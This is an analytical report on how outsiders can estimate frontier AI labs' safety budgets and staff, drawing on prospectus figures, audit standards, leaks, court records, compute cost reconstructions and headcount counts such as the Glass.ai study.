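The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditors of listed companies. Under its standard AS 3101, an auditor states whether the financial statements, including their notes, fairly present the company's financial position, results and cash flows in all material respects under the accounting rules. The auditor may test whether a cost belongs in R&D, but has no reason to test whether the work was safety research. If Anthropic reclassified a $100m research project from capabilities to safety in its internal records, every number in the audited accounts would stay the same.

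The audit doesn't cover all the accounts in a prospectus either. The nine-month figures in Anthropic's first amendment are unaudited. Auditors often review such figures under another standard, AS 4105, but a review mainly involves questioning management and comparing numbers. It provides less evidence than an audit, so the 2026 totals are somewhat less reliable than those for earlier full years.

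The auditor's opinion on the financial statements doesn't cover a safety figure in a blog post or in the narrative part of a prospectus. For annual reports, AS 2710 requires the auditor to read the surrounding text and consider whether it materially conflicts with the accounts. This would offer little protection against a wrong safety share, because accounts without a line for safety spending contain nothing for it to conflict with.

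Underwriters, the banks that sell the stock, usually ask the auditor for a private "comfort letter" about other figures in the prospectus. Under AS 6101, the auditor may comment only on certain information, mainly amounts from accounting records that are subject to the company's financial controls. A safety share based on researchers' own descriptions of their projects would probably not qualify. A company could pay for separate assurance of its safety figure, but the normal audit doesn't include that work.

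When a company registers securities with the SEC, commission staff can question its disclosures and ask for changes, but they don't audit its books. The cover of the S-1 states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and this remains true after the SEC lets the registration take effect.

### Liability for false statements

A company can still be liable for a false figure that no auditor has checked. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement anywhere in the registration statement, including the narrative sections. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages can't exceed the offering price. Anthropic's offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, so the theoretical maximum is about $81bn, not counting any extra shares for the underwriters.

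Investors suing over a blog post would usually rely on Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. A false safety share is therefore easier to sue over in a prospectus than in a blog post, which makes the prospectus figure somewhat more credible, even though neither is audited.

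Vague statements carry less legal risk because courts often dismiss lawsuits over general corporate optimism, reasoning that a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the S-1, alongside a warning that Anthropic can't assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such language would be hard to prove false. Even a precise percentage for safety spending would be hard to challenge in court if the company hadn't defined safety, since it could defend almost any plausible classification.

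Companies also face less legal risk for omitting information than for misstating it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue over an omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Liability therefore makes companies more careful with the safety figures they publish, but also gives them a reason not to publish any.

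### When the lab is part of a larger company

Anthropic's accounts are unusually easy to use because AI is almost its whole business. By contrast, Alphabet's $49.3bn of R&D expenses in 2024 covered search, advertising, phones and self-driving cars as well as Google DeepMind. Alphabet reports the shared development of its general AI models with other corporate costs, outside its three segments (Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets). An outsider can't work out Google DeepMind's total budget from these figures, let alone its safety budget.

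DeepMind's British subsidiary files its own accounts in the UK, but they cover that legal entity rather than the whole lab. Since 2023 Google DeepMind has also included the former Google Brain team, many of whose members worked for Google in the United States.

Meta reported $43.9bn of R&D expenses in 2024, but it has only two segments, Family of Apps and Reality Labs, and does not report its AI lab as a separate one. In 2021 the company said that it had spent more than $13bn on "safety and security" since 2016, but much of this went on policing content and accounts on its social networks, so the total is not a measure of spending on AI safety.

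Changes in a lab's safety spending are also harder to detect when the lab belongs to a large group. Suppose the invented lab, which spends $200m of its $5bn R&D budget on safety, is part of a group that spends $50bn on R&D. Safety is 4% of the lab's R&D budget but 0.4% of the group's. If the lab doubled its safety spending, the group's R&D spending would rise by only 0.4%, which outsiders could not distinguish from ordinary growth. The amount is also less likely to be material to the group's investors than to a standalone lab's.

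SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which develops the Grok models but has also agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5bn of computing capacity, at about $3.1bn a month once fully delivered. Separate figures for SpaceX's AI business would be more useful than group totals, but they could still combine the cost of developing Grok with the cost of running data centers for a competitor. Dividing SpaceXAI's safety spending by that total would understate the share spent on safety. The same capacity would also appear in Anthropic's expenses, so an analyst adding up compute spending across the industry would have to avoid counting it twice.

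## Leaked documents and court records

Leaks and court records can reveal figures that a company would never have published. But someone chooses what to disclose, and that person's reasons affect what outsiders learn.

### Who chooses what comes out

A leaked financial document, such as a draft prospectus, is usually the company's own work, but the leaker chooses when and to whom to pass it, and reporters choose which figures to print. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's draft prospectus had circulated among investors, and Reuters and other outlets had viewed it. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) leads with the draft's net loss of $42bn for 2025, then explains that about $34bn of it was an accounting charge. Such reporting is more likely to lose context than to get a number wrong, and it favors totals big enough for a headline.

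People who leak internal messages choose which ones to release, often during a dispute. Suppose a safety team makes 20 requests for compute in a year, and managers grant 15 and refuse five. If staff leak 20% of the refusals but only 2% of the approvals, about 77% of the leaked decisions will on average be refusals, although managers refused only 25% of the requests. Outsiders relying on the leaks would then overestimate how often managers refuse, even if every message were genuine.

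In discovery, each side of a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. Many of these stay confidential, and the public mostly sees what a party attaches to a filing or shows at trial. Each party picks what helps its case, but the other side can respond, and Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets it introduce the rest of a document if fairness requires it. Court records therefore lose less context than leaked messages do. However, judges can seal commercially sensitive records, and a detailed research budget is an obvious candidate.

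### Anthropic's draft and the public version

Anthropic's prospectus is a rare case in which outsiders can check a leak against a published original. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC. Reuters described a draft on 28 and 29 September, the Wall Street Journal described a newer one in October, and the public version followed on 26 October.

The table compares the 2025 results in the September draft with those in the public version, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and by the Hindustan Times. Operating expenses in the last column are revenue plus the operating loss.

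| 2025, in billions of dollars | September draft | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | nearly 4.6 | 4.585 |
| Operating expenses | 12.65 | 12.645 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 8.060 |
| Accounting charge | about 34 | 34.3 |
| Net loss | about 42 | 41.965 |

The figures in the two drafts match to within rounding. The September draft lists compute and infrastructure at $7.33bn, and the October draft lists $7.3bn, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. All the figures cover a year that had ended months earlier, so Anthropic had little reason to revise them.

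Future commitments did change. The September amounts below come from the Reuters report carried in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the public version's amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the amount for SpaceXAI. The total is from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which adds up seven suppliers' contracts. The amount for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, is from the October draft. The Broadcom amount is the total minus all the others.

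| Commitments, in billions of dollars | September draft | Public version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | +3.4 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | +13.5 |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | about 161 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | +36.0 |
| AMD | more than 20 | outside this total | −20 |
| Nscale and Lambda | outside this total | up to 86 | +86 |
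| **Total** | **518** | **637** | **+119** |

New and enlarged contracts account for at least part of the increase. Anthropic signed or amended several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October. Larger contracts probably explain the changes for Google and Microsoft too. The October draft still had the old amounts for both, so the new ones must have been added shortly before publication. Nscale and Lambda may have been new suppliers, or Reuters may have left them out of its total for six partners. AMD's absence from Kahawatungu's list doesn't mean its deal fell through.

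Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518bn, but the comparison shows that the figures only add up to this total if they include the full $84.5bn for SpaceXAI. That amount was a maximum, and Anthropic could cancel most of it at 90 days' notice. The commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom come to $414bn, or 80% of the total, the same share that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

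Anthropic left the total blank in the public version, and outsiders' estimates of it varied. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630bn across seven contracts. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807bn, which includes conditional agreements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had earlier put the October draft's total at up to $750bn, of which up to $150bn was still under negotiation. Anthropic then gave a total of $895.4bn in its amendment of 2 November and raised it to $900.9bn on 10 November, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The published total rose by 74% in six weeks, mostly because people were counting different things.

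Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, complained in September that "people are just reacting to a draft", as The Business Times reported. His complaint was fair regarding the draft's commitments, but its 2025 results were already final.

However, the accuracy of the prospectus leak is little reason to trust a leaked memo about safety staffing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so anyone who misreported the draft could expect to be exposed within weeks. No public version of a staffing memo is expected, so readers could not check the leak in the same way.

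### Court records on safety resources

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The best-known records from *Musk v. OpenAI* are about control of the company and its total funding, but a few relate to safety resources.

In March 2024 OpenAI responded to Musk's lawsuit by publishing some of the founders' old emails. In one from November 2015, Musk urged his colleagues to announce $1bn of funding because $100m would sound hopeless, and OpenAI announced $1bn of commitments the next month. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, the nonprofit actually raised less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors. Nobody gave these figures under oath, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. But Musk's complaint put his contributions at more than $44m, and opposing parties have little reason to agree on a false number. An analyst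 who treated the $1bn as OpenAI's budget would have understated safety's share by a factor of about seven. Neither figure separates safety from other research.

The 2026 trial produced sworn testimony about staffing. Musk's side presented Rosie Campbell, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her team, which prepared for highly capable AI. She testified that the company had become more focused on products. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she accepted that building such AI probably required a great deal of money and said she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her testimony is good evidence that a team closed, but she gave no count of safety staff before and after. The closure alone doesn't show that the number fell, because OpenAI could have moved the team's members to other safety work.

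Time for testing is also a safety resource. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had cut GPT-4o's planned safety testing from months to one week. A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove and usually isn't sworn. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The Washington Post had already reported the one-week test in July 2024, when OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners. If the parents' lawyers relied on that article, the complaint doesn't independently confirm it.

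### Weighing a leaked document

Suppose a newspaper obtains a slide from the invented lab that reads "Safety: 8% of compute". An analyst would want to know whether the slide is genuine, how old it is, what it leaves out, whether the 8% was planned or actually spent, and whether an independent source can confirm it.

The company may not confirm whether a leaked document is authentic. Anthropic declined to comment on its draft, as many companies would whether a document was real or forged. If a document's totals agree with its parts, as they did for the $518bn, that is some evidence that it is genuine, though a careful forger could make them agree too. Details that nobody outside the company could have known, and that later prove correct, are stronger evidence.

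An accurate document can mislead if it is out of date. Anthropic's draft listed $20.28bn in cash and short-term investments as of 31 December 2025, while the public version listed $131.65bn as of 30 June 2026. Anyone who took the draft's figure as current in October would have been wrong by more than $110bn. The slide's 8% could also be out of date.

Missing notes and definitions matter as much as missing pages. Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 include $1.5bn for settling *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors. The Los Angeles Times' summary of the draft gives the total without mentioning the settlement. Excluding this one-off cost would raise safety's share of operating expenses by about 13%. The slide doesn't define safety or specify whether "compute" includes serving customers.

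Budgets and contracts describe what a company intends to do, so usage records would be better evidence of what it did. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classifies $213.8bn of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable, and only $4.3bn of that is due by the end of September 2027. Safety budgets can be just as uncertain, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly found in its quarterly budget rounds. If the slide comes from a planning meeting, the 8% may be what the safety team asked for rather than what it got.

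Several articles about a leak may all depend on one document, or on one reporter who saw it. Dina acknowledged that The Next Web had not seen Anthropic's draft and was relying on Reuters. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a leak supporting it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The leak raises the probability to 80%. A second, equally strong and independent leak would raise it to 94%, but ten more articles about the first leak would leave it at 80%.

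Anthropic and SpaceX are closer to being independent sources on their contract, because each has described it in its own filings and is responsible for any errors in them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the two descriptions. SpaceX's prospectus in June gave a price of $1.25bn a month, while Anthropic's filing in October gave about $3.1bn at full delivery. The companies had changed the terms in between, so the figures don't contradict each other. An analyst should compare the dates of two sources before treating a difference between them as an error.

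### Why safety's part seldom leaks

Totals are easier to leak because more people have them. Investors, bankers and auditors all see a company's main costs, and the supplier in every large compute contract knows its value. SpaceX knows how much Anthropic agreed to pay for its chips, but not how much of the chips' time goes to safety research. Only people inside Anthropic could know that, and they may have no figure to leak except for the July week behind the company's 6% estimate.

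The people most likely to leak tend not to know a company's total spending on safety. Investors care about revenue and total costs because these affect the value of their shares. Safety researchers care about safety resources but may know only how much compute one team received, and using that figure as the company's total would leave out safety work elsewhere. Lawsuits add little information about this spending, because lawyers ask for documents that bear on their claims, and few claims depend on the share of a budget that went to safety.

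Even when a safety budget document leaks, outsiders may still struggle to interpret it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents. The New York Times reported that one of them assigned 87% of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. A Facebook spokesman replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out fact-checking partners, most of whom were outside the United States. To test that reply, outsiders would have needed to know how much Facebook spent on those partners and where. Even then, they would have known how Facebook divided one safety budget between countries, but not what share of the company's total spending that budget made up.

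## Reconstructing budgets from accounts and computing costs

Without a published or leaked total for safety spending, analysts have to estimate one from other figures. They can start from the company's total spending and estimate the share that goes to safety, or start from its safety staff and add up the costs.

### The two routes

In the top-down route, the analyst takes total spending, subtracts the cost of serving customers, and multiplies the rest by an assumed safety share:

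**safety spending = (total spending − cost of serving customers) × safety share**

In the bottom-up route, the analyst multiplies the number of safety staff by the average cost of employing one, then adds the compute their projects use:

**safety spending = safety staff × cost per head + compute for their projects**

The invented lab spends $8bn, including $3bn on compute for serving customers. Its safety spending is ($8bn − $3bn) × 4% = $200m from the top down and 80 × $1m + $120m = $200m from the bottom up.

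The results match because the inputs are perfect. An analyst who knew only that 8% of the lab's researchers work on safety might use 8% as the safety share and get $400m. Another who found only 50 of the 80 safety researchers, along with the $75m of compute they use, would get $125m. Bottom-up estimates tend to be low because analysts can add up only what they find. Top-down estimates can be too high or too low, depending on the assumed share.

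### Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI

The top-down route requires an estimate of how a company divides its compute between R&D and customers. Epoch AI made one for OpenAI in 2024, using reports in The Information and the New York Times. The figures came from documents that OpenAI had given investors that September, so they included a projection for the last quarter.

According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3bn on training compute, $1.8bn on inference (running finished models) and $1bn on research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted the $1bn charge as $2bn of spending and estimated R&D compute, meaning training and research together, at $5bn. Assuming three years would have raised the estimate to $6bn. Epoch AI combined the two categories because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

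Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5bn went to final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it estimated from satellite images and other evidence that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the three low values gives $130m and multiplying the three high values gives $1.2bn, but the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. If their errors are independent and proportional, the 10th-to-90th percentile range for the cost is about $205m to $750m. Other models were harder to estimate. For the video model Sora Turbo, the top of the range for training computation is 100 times the bottom.

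Final training runs came to about $500m, or roughly 10% of R&D compute, according to Epoch AI. The full split is:

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | 0.5 | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other R&D | 4.5 | 66% |
| Serving customers | 1.8 | 26% |

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run from the size of the model or the cluster. Most safety research probably falls within the other $4.5bn, where they have no comparable information on which to base an estimate.

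The split between R&D and inference compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI reports a projection of about $9bn for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. For August to December of that year, it estimated $4bn of inference costs on $6bn of revenue by assuming that the two were proportional. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, describes an audited statement that puts OpenAI's full-year revenue at $13.07bn. At the same ratio, inference would have cost about $8.7bn, or half of OpenAI's compute, up from a quarter in 2024. Anthropic's split moved the other way. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. An analyst without a current split therefore can't safely use last year's or a competitor's.

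Electricity provides a separate check on the total. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts such figures into chips using the mix of models Nvidia sold each year, and estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. At $1.50 to $3 an hour per H100 equivalent, the average capacity over 2025 would have cost $14bn to $27bn. The same calculation for 2024 gives $3.2bn to $6.4bn, less than the $6.8bn in the table, perhaps because older chips cost more for the same computing power. Power figures don't depend on how a company sorts its costs, but they give no information about how the chips were used.

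### How the estimates held up

The audited figures in Anthropic's S-1 show the source of the $3bn error in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The estimate relied on reports in The Information, which gave $4.1bn for training, and Epoch AI took this to be R&D compute. The reports also gave a gross margin of 40% on $4.5bn of revenue, which suggested that inference cost the other 60%, or $2.7bn.

| Anthropic in 2025, billions of dollars | Epoch AI's estimate | Later figure | Error |
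|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.8 | 7.33 | −7% |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 5.32 | −45% |
| Total | 9.7 | 12.65 | −23% |

The compute estimate was good, but the estimate for everything else was little more than half the real amount. The $1.5bn copyright settlement accounts for much of the gap; without it, the estimate would have been 24% too low. Epoch AI's use of projected EBITDA to derive the total may also have contributed. EBITDA is a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation and amortisation, and many companies' versions also leave out stock-based pay. Epoch AI meant to include such costs, but its source may already have removed them.

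The evidence on OpenAI is less direct. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15bn. The company's audited results, which the journalist Ed Zitron later reported and the Financial Times verified, showed $34bn of costs. Cape Fear Advisors note that close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction, but the payments to Microsoft may include more than compute, and OpenAI also rents compute from other suppliers.

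### Anthropic from the top down

Anthropic spent $8.95bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Before its S-1 became public, an analyst might have assumed that 50–70% of this was for R&D. If safety's 6% share of R&D compute in one July week had held throughout the six months, safety compute would have cost:

- $8.95bn × 50% × 6% = about $270m at the low end
- $8.95bn × 70% × 6% = about $380m at the high end

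Replacing the assumed range with the $5.93bn minimum from Tom's Hardware, which includes internal use, gives an estimate of $356m for safety. If free access to Claude had cost nothing rather than $640m, the remaining compute would be $6.57bn and the safety estimate $394m.

However, internal use includes work that isn't R&D, such as lawyers and salespeople using Claude. If such work accounted for a tenth of the $5.93bn, the estimate for safety compute would fall to about $320m.

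The table shows how the $356m estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. The range for total compute applies the 7% error in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate in both directions. The range for the safety share is illustrative, since mixed work or an unusual July week could put the true share above or below 6%.

| Input | Value used | Range | Safety compute in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
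| Total compute | $8.95bn | ±7%, if it had to be estimated | $330m–$380m |
| Part not spent on serving users | 66% | 66–73% | $360m–$390m |
| Safety share | 6% | 3–10% | $180m–$590m |

Because the formula multiplies the inputs, a 1% change in any of them changes the answer by 1%. The safety share matters most because it is by far the most uncertain input. The S-1 gave outsiders much better figures for the first two inputs but left the answer almost as uncertain as before.

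Applying one week's share to six months is also risky when spending grows so fast. Anthropic's compute spending was $433m in all of 2023 and nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its revenue per dollar of compute implies that it spent about $3.4bn in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.5bn in the second. The July week fell in a quarter when Anthropic spent almost three times as much as in the first quarter.

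The $356m estimate assumes that safety compute grew in step with the total. At the third quarter's average rate of spending, and with the same split, 6% of R&D compute is about $30m a week. If Anthropic had spent that amount on safety every week, the six-month figure would be about $780m. That is probably too high, since safety would then have taken about 13% of R&D compute in the first half of the year. If safety compute grew faster than the rest, the true amount was below $356m.

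### Why totals can't reveal the safety share

R&D compute spending includes safety compute, but an analyst cannot work out the safety share from the total alone. For example, a total of $5.93bn is consistent with either $60m or $600m of safety compute.

Adding more quarters doesn't help determine safety's share, because each new total brings another unknown share. Assuming that the share stayed constant doesn't help either, since any constant share is consistent with the same totals. A finer breakdown would help only if one of its lines separated safety from other work. For example, if final training runs took 10% of R&D compute and contained no safety work, safety's share could still be anything up to 90%.

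The top-down estimate also can't be used to check the 6%, because the analyst multiplied $5.93bn by that share to get $356m. The dollar figure therefore adds no evidence about Anthropic's priorities beyond the July percentage.

### Anthropic from the bottom up

The bottom-up method requires a count of safety staff and a cost per head. The only count available for Anthropic is the disputed outside estimate of 119, and outsiders have to infer the cost per head.

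One method divides Anthropic's 2025 costs other than compute and the copyright settlement, about $3.8bn, by its roughly 2,000 employees in September of that year. This gives $1.9m per employee, which is probably too high because the costs include rent, marketing and partners' fees. Another method uses staff costs as a share of expenses at similar companies, which were 15% at Minimax and 23% at Z.ai in the filings that Epoch AI used. Applying those shares to Anthropic's expenses, excluding the settlement, gives $0.9m to $1.3m per employee. Neither method gives a separate figure for researchers, who probably cost more than the average employee.

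At $1m to $2m per person a year, 119 safety staff would cost about $60m to $120m over six months. Adding $356m of compute brings safety spending to $415m–475m. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expenses for the period at $9.74bn, so safety would be 4.3–4.9% of that. With three times as many safety staff, the share would be 5.5–7.3%.

This calculation relies on the top-down route for its compute figure. A full bottom-up estimate would list Anthropic's safety projects and price the chip-hours each one used. Outsiders can't do this, but they can check whether the top-down figure is plausible for the number of staff. At $2 per hour, $356m pays for about 41,000 H100s running continuously for six months. That is around 340 chips for each of the 119 people, and the total matches Epoch AI's low estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. The staff count may be too low, a few projects may use enormous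 amounts of compute, or Anthropic's compute category may include work by people missing from the outside count.

### Discounts and owned chips

Differences in compute prices between projects can distort the top-down calculation. Suppose safety uses 6% of a company's chip-hours and runs on chips rented under a long contract at $1.50 an hour, while everything else runs on short-term capacity at $3. Safety would then account for only 3.1% of compute spending. A bottom-up estimate that prices chip-hours at public rates will be too high if the company gets a discount.

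Changes in price can also look like changes in the amount of compute. Anthropic's compute spending rose by nearly 80% from the second quarter to the third. The company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5bn of expensive short-term capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that temporary discounts from SpaceX had expired. If the short-term capacity cost twice the usual price, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose by only about a third. If safety's chip-hours stayed constant, its share of total chip-hours would then fall by a quarter, while its share of spending could fall by much more.

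The same safety experiments could also look cheaper in the accounts of a company that owns its chips than in those of one that rents them. A company that rents usually records an expense as it uses the capacity, while one that buys spreads the purchase price over several years. A $30,000 chip spread over five years costs $6,000 a year, plus electricity and buildings. Renting one continuously at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year.

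This matters most for comparisons with Google and Meta, which own large numbers of chips. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes that each company's AI lab uses half of the company's compute. If the true share were 30%, this assumption would overstate the lab's compute by two thirds.

Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom may raise a similar problem. Tom's Hardware puts the rent at $161.2bn, excluding interest. If Anthropic's accounts treat the leases as financed purchases, the interest will appear outside operating expenses, and an analyst who counts only those expenses will miss part of the cost.

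### Pay in shares

Stock-based pay is a large part of what an AI researcher costs, but companies often exclude it from the adjusted profits they highlight. Sacra, an investment research site, notes that Anthropic's adjusted results leave it out. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5bn and an actual operating loss of $0.57bn. About $2bn of the difference came from donation matching, and the remaining $1.1bn was probably mostly stock-based pay. That is around $200,000 per employee for the quarter, or $800,000 a year.

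Including this pay can also change safety's share of R&D spending, because it raises the cost of staff relative to compute. If each researcher at the invented lab receives another $1m in stock, safety spending rises from $200m to $280m and total R&D spending from $5bn to $6bn. Safety's share rises from 4% to 4.7%, even though the lab assigns the same staff and compute to safety.

US accounting rules generally base the expense of share awards on the shares' value when the company grants them, so the expense can be far below what staff eventually receive. Some private companies grant shares that staff can keep only if the company lists, and they record much of the accumulated cost at the listing. Uber, for example, recorded $3.9bn of stock-based pay in the quarter it listed in 2019. If Anthropic's awards work this way, its cost per head for late 2026 will include pay for work done in earlier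 years.

### Commitments and spending

Anthropic has $895.4bn of purchase and lease commitments, some of which are conditional or cancelable. Multiplying that total by 66% for R&D and 6% for safety gives an estimate of $35bn for safety compute, but Anthropic hasn't assigned that capacity to safety.

Most of the money is also years away. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total before December 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Digitec puts the amount due in the next twelve months at $70bn.

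Using commitments as the denominator has the opposite effect. If Anthropic spends $356m on safety compute every six months, that is $712m a year, or 0.08% of its commitments. This percentage divides one year's spending by nearly two decades of contracts, so a new contract could lower it even in a year when Anthropic spent more on safety.

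## Counting safety staff from public profiles and job advertisements

A bottom-up budget needs a count of safety staff. Developers don't publish one, so outsiders estimate it from public sources. An analyst gathers LinkedIn profiles, company web pages, research papers and news articles that connect people with the company, then sets a rule for what counts as safety work. The analyst applies this rule to each person by hand, with a keyword search or with a language model. One researcher may appear on LinkedIn, on a team page and in a paper's author list under slightly different names, so the analyst must merge duplicates. Finally, the analyst divides the count by an estimate of the company's total staff to get the share who work on safety.

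In the best-documented example of the method, *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many skilled machine-learning researchers work at 403 consulting firms. They defined a skilled researcher as someone who can, for instance, train a language model from scratch. Two reviewers applied the definition to 585 CVs, and the team compared the results of automated searches with the reviewers' judgments. Nobody seems to have tested a count of safety staff at frontier developers in this way.

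### The Glass.ai count

Olson (2026) published the Glass.ai count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* on 18 March 2026. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or at most 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined.

Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff that included people in security work, temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties. Olson describes all 373 as working full time on safety, which is doubtful for the bug bounty participants because many people who report flaws for a reward have other jobs.

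All the companies that replied said the count was too low, but none gave another figure. xAI did not reply. According to the full column in Mint, OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said an "extensive team" contributed across the company.

Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, but a count of full-time safety staff is meant to exclude people who spend only part of their time on it. Anthropic also said that Glass.ai's count of 119 was well below the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". If that is right, Glass.ai missed many of the people it was trying to count.

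These objections are some evidence that the count is too low, because the companies know their own staff. But a company that thought the count was too high would have had little reason to say so, and Anthropic's complaint would hold whether the true figure was 200 or 600.

The denominator is also uncertain. In August 2025 Schons and colleagues recorded LinkedIn staff totals of 6,500 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 3,000 for xAI and 2,000 for Anthropic. The sum, 18,000, is far more than Olson's figure seven months later, and 373 would be only 2.1% of it. LinkedIn totals can include contractors and people who have left. Olson's column puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, well below the LinkedIn figure, but Anthropic's LinkedIn total matched the roughly 2,000 employees implied by the company's later filings.

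The safety share also depends heavily on the date of the total headcount. Those filings show that Anthropic grew from about 2,000 employees to 5,300 in the year to September 2026, so it had about 3,200 in March if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The 119 safety staff would be 3.7% of the March estimate, 6% of the earlier total and 2.2% of the later one.

A narrower count gives much lower numbers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 40 people worked on technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. If the number of technical safety researchers at Anthropic had grown at the same rate as the company, it would have reached about 65 by March 2026, little more than half of Glass.ai's 119. Much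 of the remaining gap is probably due to Glass.ai's broader definition, which included more than technical research.

### Precision and recall

Two quantities determine how far a count is from the truth. Precision is the part of the people found who truly do safety work. Recall is the part of the true safety staff whom the search finds. An analyst who knows both can correct the count:

**true number = number found × precision ÷ recall**

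Multiplying the count by precision removes the people who don't belong on the list, and dividing by recall adds those the search missed. Nobody has measured either quantity for Glass.ai, but suppose its precision was 0.8 and its recall 0.5. About 298 of the 373 people would be real safety staff, and since the search found only half of all safety staff, the true number would be about 597. Safety's share of 11,000 employees would rise from 3.4% to 5.4%.

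A raw count is too low when recall is lower than precision, and too high when precision is lower. Schons and colleagues' tests include both cases. Their reviewers identified 153 skilled researchers among the 585 CVs, and three of the automated searches found these numbers:

| Search method | People found | Correctly found | Precision | Recall | Error in raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 54 | 46 | 0.85 | 0.30 | −65% |
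| Claude Sonnet 4 | 101 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.59 | −34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 183 | 109 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +20% |

Three searches of the same CVs for the same kind of person gave totals that differed more than threefold. The keyword filter produced few false positives but missed 70% of the researchers.

A keyword filter's precision depends on how common the target is, so an analyst can't assume that precision measured in one group will hold in another. About 26% of the people in the test set were skilled researchers. In a company of 1,000 people with only 50 skilled researchers, the same filter would find about 15 of them and wrongly include about 18 other people. Its precision would fall from 0.85 to 0.46. An analyst who still used 0.85 in the formula would estimate more than 90 researchers instead of 50.

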